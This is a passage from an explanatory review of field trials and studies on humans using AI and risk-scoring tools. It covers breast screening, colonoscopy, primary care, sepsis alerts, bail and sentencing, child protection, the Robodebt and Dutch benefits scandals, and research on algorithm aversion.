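Diagnosing a written case correctly is also only one step towards improving a patient's health. In one trial that Barone and colleagues review, clinicians using an AI system called AMIE included the right disease in a list of ten for 51.7% of difficult cases, compared with 44.4% for clinicians using ordinary search tools. A patient benefits only if the doctor then orders the right test and the treatment works, which researchers can find out only by studying real patients.

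## Trials and observation in working clinics

Trials in working clinics can follow patients for years. They also test software under ordinary conditions, where staff are busy and a doctor may read hundreds of normal scans before one that shows cancer.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report.

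In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read each scan once without the marks before turning them on. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

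The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, and they knew which group they were reading. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the work saved in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. These results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, so a rise would have been a serious argument against using one reader.

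| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
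| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This saved about 970 hours, at the rate of 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

### Not worse, but not proven better

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to show that the new method was not unacceptably worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2 between the groups. The actual ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed narrowly, because the upper limit of the interval was just below 1.2.

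The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the 12% lower rate of interval cancers does not prove that AI-supported reading is better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the absolute difference at 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70 fewer to 28 more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases.

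The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). But sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, and most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the comparison group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity can therefore rise even if some of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed anyone.

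The types of cancer found give some reassurance about this. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade, least threatening non-invasive cancers. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres in the AI group (38 against 48), but they report this as a descriptive result and did not formally test the difference. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists further limits: the results come from one country, one program and fairly experienced radiologists.

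### One radiologist instead of two

In MASAI, the AI program partly supported radiologists and partly replaced them. A radiologist read every scan, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. But only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group scored 10 and went to two readers. For nearly all the others, the program replaced the second radiologist, and no doctor decided case by case that one reader was enough.

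Lång and colleagues' interim results, from the first 40,000 women in the AI group, help show what the remaining reader contributed.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If the program had cleared every scan that scored 1 to 7 by itself, radiologists would have saved about 600 hours and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers. A screening programme would have to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth about 100 hours of a radiologist's time, when radiologists are scarce and have other patients. That decision depends on a weight like R in the referral clinic, which can't be determined from the trial.

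At the other end of the scale, radiologists often overrode the program, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans had the extra flag. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls from 1,110 to about 1,500. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision to keep false alarms down.

Some of those overrides may have been mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same program on past Norwegian scans and found that 45% of interval cancers had received the top score at the earlier screening. If the Swedish scans were similar, radiologists had cleared a good number of women whose scans the program rated as high-risk and who later developed cancer. To judge the overrides, one would have to count those women as well as the false alarms that the radiologists prevented. (A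 newer version of the program gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, but to no more of the interval cancers.)

The designers hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and that a high score would make them look harder. The false positive rate did not rise, so Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias. But they warn that radiologists may come to rely on the program too much once trials have shown it to be safe. The trial recruited for only 20 months, so it can't show how carefully radiologists will read low-scoring scans after ten years of using the program.

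### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Doctors who get used to software may also do worse when they work without it. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The usual measure of its quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible growths on the screen can raise this rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

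Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021. Once they had introduced it, the clinics used AI only on randomly scheduled days. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5).

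This is the main evidence that AI weakens clinicians' skills, but it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group of clinics that continued without the software. Anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long each examination took.

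Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline in detection rates after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so it is hard to rule out a change in the mix of patients. The clinics that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results were partly luck.

Another figure fits a change in patients. On days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. Deskilling could produce this pattern only if the software failed to make up for the loss it had caused. A different mix of patients would lower both figures without any loss of skill. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

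Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated and less focused without it. If that is the cause, the effect might disappear soon after a clinic stops using the software.

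In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients with a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
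|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors. After its removal, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The results therefore give no clear evidence that the software eroded the doctors' skills or taught the inexperienced ones anything lasting.

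The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

If doctors do become less careful on days without software, many trials have exaggerated its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors who treat a trial's control group often use the software with other patients, so their unaided results may be worse than they would have been in a clinic that never had it. The same objection applies to MASAI, because its radiologists read scans for both groups. However, the control group's detection rate was 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, which matches the trial planners' figure of 5 for the screening programme's usual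 rate and is some evidence against the objection.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

There is less evidence on language models in everyday care. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with real patients, but its author chose studies by hand and missed several.

The best-known field study took place in Nairobi, in 15 clinics run by the company Penda Health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. The clinician then decided how to respond. This is close to the critic's role that Miller recommends, because the tool responds to the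 clinician's own plan.

Independent physicians then reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. If 20 visits in every 100 would otherwise include a diagnostic error, a 16% reduction leaves about 17.

The patients were real and had ordinary complaints, so the result is more informative about daily practice than a test on difficult written cases. But the reviewers judged the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so only a very large study could detect a benefit of this kind. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, helped to run the study.

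### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Hospitals sometimes adopt software long before anyone outside its developer has tested it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis alert made by Epic, which supplies their electronic records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the alert's scores against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

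At a recommended setting, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites the study's area under the curve, an overall measure of performance, of 0.63. This means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% by chance. The company had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

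Even the correct alerts often came too late to help or concerned patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the patients the system identified had not received antibiotics promptly. A hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

The model is old and simple by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what newer systems can do. But it shows a weakness in human oversight that better models won't remove. A doctor at the bedside can recognise a false alarm, but she can't tell from her own patients that the software misses two cases in three. To find that out, someone has to compare the alerts with the outcomes of thousands of patients.

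### The missing comparison with AI alone

MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. The Kenyan study compared clinicians with and without an AI tool. Neither had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can show augmentation (people doing better with AI than without it) but not synergy (the combination doing better than either people or AI alone). Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final decision with keeping false alarms down, which is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

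Another Swedish study compared AI alone with two radiologists, with each reading the same mammograms independently. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the AI did about as well as the two radiologists. However, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists met to discuss the scans the program flagged before any woman was recalled. The study therefore shows that software can pick out scans for radiologists to discuss, but not that it can decide whom to recall.

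*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimates what might happen if AI made the screening decisions itself. In its simulation, AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for two radiologists, but produced many more false alarms, 4,097 in total. Combining AI with a radiologist gave the best value for money. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including how often radiologists would correct the software.

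Software already makes one kind of screening decision without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Among 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the condition and 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist checked its results before the patients received them. Both figures met the targets agreed with the American regulator. The trial compared the program with a reference diagnosis rather than with doctors doing the same job, so it doesn't show whether patients should prefer the program or a doctor. Where specialists are scarce, however, many patients may otherwise get no examination at all.

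## Field studies of courts and public agencies

Courts and public agencies often give officials scores for risks such as rearrest, and officials are usually free to ignore them. How officials use these scores is harder to study than decisions in a clinic. Researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem, and judges have aims beyond the outcomes the scores predict, such as matching the punishment to the blame.

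Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on courts and finds that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Many people fear that officials will simply do what a tool's score suggests, but *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to one such tool, argues that many researchers assume this without any evidence.

### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

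In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge had seen a report from a program called COMPAS, which rated Loomis as high-risk. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not challenge how it calculated his score.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the reports to carry written warnings about the program's limits.

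The ruling depends on judges being able to give the score its proper weight, although they can't see how the program works either. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. Researchers can't test a claim like that from one case, so they have to compare many cases with and without scores. Such comparisons matter because the tools are widespread. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 American states that used them at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties did.

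### Young offenders in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where the legislature had lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994. To free prison beds, it wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a checklist that gave each offender points for age, criminal record, employment and other facts, to predict who would be convicted of another felony. From July 2002, courts across the state used it for drug, theft and fraud offenders who had no violent convictions and would otherwise face jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative, such as probation or a shorter jail term. Judges could follow or ignore the recommendation, and either choice complied with the state's sentencing guidelines.

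People who scored just below the cut-off were much like those just above it, except that judges saw a recommendation for an alternative punishment for the lower-scoring group. That group was 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, but judges followed only 44% of them.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the score was introduced. On average, eligible offenders went to jail or prison as often as before, and for as long. Judges had become more lenient with low scorers but harsher with high scorers, although the policy was meant only to reduce sentences. If the score had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, this shift should have reduced crime, but new convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point.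 Stevenson and Doleac conclude only that there is no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and add that judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Age is part of the explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier spells in adult jails and prisons added only nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. After the score's introduction, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

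A researcher who scored these judges only on reoffending would count much of their leniency as error. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may have predicted the risk correctly and decided to accept it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier work, including the study of New York's bail judges, overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason. The predictions were also weak. Even Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, which limited how much crime judges could have prevented by following the score more closely.

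Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them some protection if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime. Stevenson and Doleac think this is the most likely explanation, because the score ranked offenders against one another but did not estimate how likely any of them was to reoffend.

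### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

If a low score protects judges, a recommendation might change their decisions even when it adds no information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested this with bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges could already learn whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a law added a recommendation not to require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

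Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, before and after the change. The recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to release defendants just below the cut-off without money bail. This estimate accounts for the law also making judges consider the risk level, which they seem to have done in only about 80% of cases before. Albright also found that releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that they were low-risk.

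Albright argues that this probably happens because a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant commits a crime. Court records don't show judges' motives, so there may be other explanations, such as respect for what the legislature wanted. If any of these explanations is right, the word "refer" on a doctor's screen could change what she does even if the 4% beside it stays the same. A hospital that wants to inform doctors without steering them could leave out the recommendation.

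Kentucky's recommendations also had unequal effects. Among defendants who qualified for leniency, releases without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white people and 9.4 points for Black people. White defendants with low scores were more likely than Black defendants with the same scores to be released without paying. Most of the difference in the increases arose between courts, since judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. There is less evidence that individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently.

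Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that the effects of Kentucky's law faded as judges returned to their old habits. More people went free before trial, but missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. After accounting for regional trends, the study found no change in racial disparities in detention. This doesn't contradict the law's unequal effect on money bail, because some people pay bail and go home.

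### Bail judges who override the score

The Virginia and Kentucky studies show that judges often depart from recommendations, but not whether judges have relevant information that the score lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this question in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being rearrested before trial. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

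A judge might override the score just because she prefers to release more people. To separate this preference from skill at predicting misconduct, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 83 with the lowest scores.

Some of those 83 would be people the judge had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. Like the New York study, theirs relied on differences between judges who received similar cases. Suppose judges who release 80% of low scorers see misconduct by 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending that trend suggests that 16% would misbehave if judges released everyone with a low score. Many judges released nearly all the low scorers, so the researchers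 didn't have to extend the trend far beyond the data. The conclusions depend on this step, because without it the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. At the city's release rate of 83%, that is about 20 more people for every 1,000 cases. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, an example of synergy between a person and a predictive tool in real decisions.

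The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and the defendants involved looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had committed a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The two groups had similar levels of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

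Leniency towards the young is a less convincing explanation here than in Virginia, because the law forbade judges to consider anything except risk. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results for defendants of different ages and for different kinds of misconduct. But the judges had little chance to learn unusual, decisive facts that the algorithm did not consider. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. The study is strong evidence against overrides made this way, but weaker evidence about judges who have time to investigate.

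A city can't easily use this result to let only the best judges override the score. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did better than the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones did. Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little.

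### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Random assignment allows a comparison with fewer assumptions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use before trial. The judge saw the score and its recommendation in a random selection of cases and decided the rest without them. In each case, the judge chose between releasing the person on a promise to return and demanding cash bail.

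*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains how such a trial gets around the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 700 on a promise, and 560 of them stay out of trouble. With it, the judge releases 720, and 590 stay out of trouble. Random assignment should make the number of people who would behave well if released about equal in the two groups, even though nobody knows that number exactly. The judge with the score released 30 more of these people, so about 30 fewer had to find bail money unnecessarily. Ten fewer of the released people also got into trouble (130 against 140), so the score would have helped in both ways in this invented case.

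*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports, from preliminary data, that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, which widened an existing gender gap, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences. The later analysis found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's own.

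This finding is compatible with the evidence that most bail judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off so that the algorithm released as many people as the judge, which meant they compared only how well each ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin researchers tested the recommendations with the tool's existing cut-off. The preliminary analysis suggests that these recommendations were too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. A tool that ranks people well can still make bad recommendations if its designers choose the wrong trade-off, which is the problem of R in the referral clinic.

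The researchers later gave the same decisions to a language model, and it also did worse than the judge. The model was much weaker than those of 2026, so a new test could turn out differently. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial, in Utah, to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The decisions recorded in such studies can differ greatly from what happens to defendants. In *Triage Score*, "release" means that the judge demanded no cash bail, but the person may stay in jail because of an earlier charge. In Wisconsin, some people who were ordered to pay cash bail did so and went home.

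### Child protection

Child protection workers decide in a similar way, usually with less information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff take reports of suspected abuse and neglect and choose which families to investigate. Since 2016 a program has searched county records about each family and displayed a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Staff make the decision, but they need a supervisor's approval to drop a case with a very high score.

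For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. Staff generally took account of the scores but were less likely to follow incorrect ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's allegation and could look at the family's records, which gave them grounds for doubt independent of the program. This is good evidence that staff had real control over the decisions, though the study can't show that each departure from a score was better for the child.

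Overrides in Allegheny also reduced a racial gap, unlike those in Kentucky. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of hotline decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with staff making the decisions, and would have been 20% if the score alone had chosen the families. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the program's weaknesses.

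A smaller racial gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since staff might have dropped cases in which a Black child was in danger. Later removals don't show conclusively whether they did, because removal is only a proxy for harm. If officials and courts are quicker to remove Black children, workers who go against the score will look inaccurate.

Injuries are a more independent measure. The economists Grimon and Mills ran a field experiment in a Colorado county, where teams saw scores for a random selection of the children reported to them. When teams had the scores, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities narrowed. Notes of the teams' discussions suggest that having a score let them concentrate on other details of the report, and the improvement did not come from following the scores closely. This is among the best evidence that a predictive tool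 can help people without deciding for them, but it comes from one county, and serious injuries are rare enough that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The agency running it removed most of the human checking from its decisions. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, because each payment depended on what they earned in that period. The system took a person's earnings from tax records, often a total for the whole year, and spread them evenly over the fortnights.

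Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from half a year of full-time work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported A$2,000 for each of the 13 fortnights she worked and nothing for the 13 she didn't. The system would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight and flag A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight she claimed benefits. Unless she could produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the agency could demand money she did not owe.

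Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the agency left this work to the recipients and sent far more demands than its staff could have investigated. An official checking a calculated debt would find the arithmetic correct, but the file often lacked the fortnightly earnings that would have exposed the error.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.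 In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

A more capable AI system could not have worked out a student's fortnightly earnings from an annual total. It might have warned officials that averaging was unreliable for people with irregular work, but their own lawyers had already warned them of something more serious. Robodebt therefore provides little evidence about the abilities of AI, but it is strong evidence that an agency can automate an unlawful rule and apply it to hundreds of thousands of people before a court stops it.

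### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration had officials check childcare allowance claims for fraud, but gave them little information to judge the claims by. From 2013, a risk model scored applications, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a family.

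An official could check a parent's documents but not the grounds for suspicion. Any error the official found could ruin the family, because the administration applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't prove it had paid €200 of its own share might have to return all of it. Officials also treated many parents as deliberate fraudsters, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

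Tens of thousands of families suffered, many with immigrant backgrounds. Some lost their homes or jobs, and marriages broke up under the strain of the debts. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, also blamed parliament for writing such a harsh law and the courts for upholding the strict interpretation for years. The government resigned the following month. The country's data protection authority separately found that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

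The risk model helped decide which families officials would investigate, but people had chosen the penalty and enforced it. A more accurate model that didn't use nationality would have spread suspicion more fairly. It might also have found more families with small errors in their paperwork, and the administration would have demanded the full allowance back from them too. Human involvement didn't protect these families, because the officials couldn't question the selection and had little freedom to reduce the penalty.

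### Local practice and known failures

Local conditions affect all these results. Virginia's judges could ignore the score without giving a reason, while Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the riskiest cases. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided within minutes. A score could have different effects in a court where judges face election or have few drug treatment programmes to use instead of jail. Most of the tools were simple checklists, and officials might respond differently to a language model that generates arguments for its recommendation.

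The evidence from the two benefits scandals is also limited because governments set up inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose investigators found that 90 of 100 failed benefit systems had no effective human check. This would not show the value of human checks if 90 of 100 successful systems also had none. An agency could get better evidence by auditing a random sample of its automated decisions, if it gave experienced staff the time and records to investigate them from the beginning.

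## Surveys and interviews

An audit can measure how often an agency's software is wrong. To learn whether people will accept the software's decisions, researchers have used experiments, polls and interviews. People often say they would rather have a person decide, sometimes even when they expect software to make fewer mistakes. Their answers also depend a good deal on how the question is worded and which alternatives are offered.

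### Losing trust after seeing mistakes

Many people avoid algorithms that predict better than they do, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated one cause in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people used application files to predict how successful business students had been. Some participants made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, some saw a statistical model's predictions instead, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's.

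People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. Three more experiments had the same result. In two of them, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another, people chose between betting on the model and betting on a stranger's predictions. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on that person.

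Seeing the model's predictions made people's beliefs about it more realistic. In the first experiment, people with no practice guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had seen only the model guessed 28%. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18%. But people remained far too optimistic about themselves. Those who had seen only the model thought their own guesses would come that close 33% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%.

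Most people who had practised alongside the model bet on themselves even though they rated the model slightly higher (37% against 32%), so overconfidence doesn't fully explain their choice. They may have been willing to give up a little money to back their own judgement, since the model would have earned them only 40 cents more on average.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Allowing small changes could help a hospital persuade doctors to use accurate software, but it could also help an agency win acceptance for a system that gives officials almost no control, because people who can change a score by a point or two may feel that they are making the decision.

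Aversion to algorithms isn't universal either. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters followed the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

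### Moral decisions

Predicting a student's success is mainly a question of accuracy, but a parole decision also involves punishment and mercy. In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked Americans and Canadians how permissible it was for a person or a machine to make various decisions. In one story, a child faces permanent paralysis, his parents can't be reached, and an operation that could cure him has a 5% chance of killing him. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

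| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky operation | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky operation | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | The missile misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People objected to the machine even when it made the same decision as the person, with the same result. A machine whose patient recovered scored slightly lower than a doctor whose patient died, although these ratings come from separate experiments with slightly different wording. Some stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". This might have prejudiced readers, but repeating the missile experiment without that description produced much the same gap.

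Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. In the parole experiment, participants rated the computer's capacity for feelings at 1.2 out of 5. Giving a machine an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make its decisions significantly more acceptable. The participants imagined a supercomputer called CompNet or HealthComp several years before chatbots became common, so people might answer differently now.

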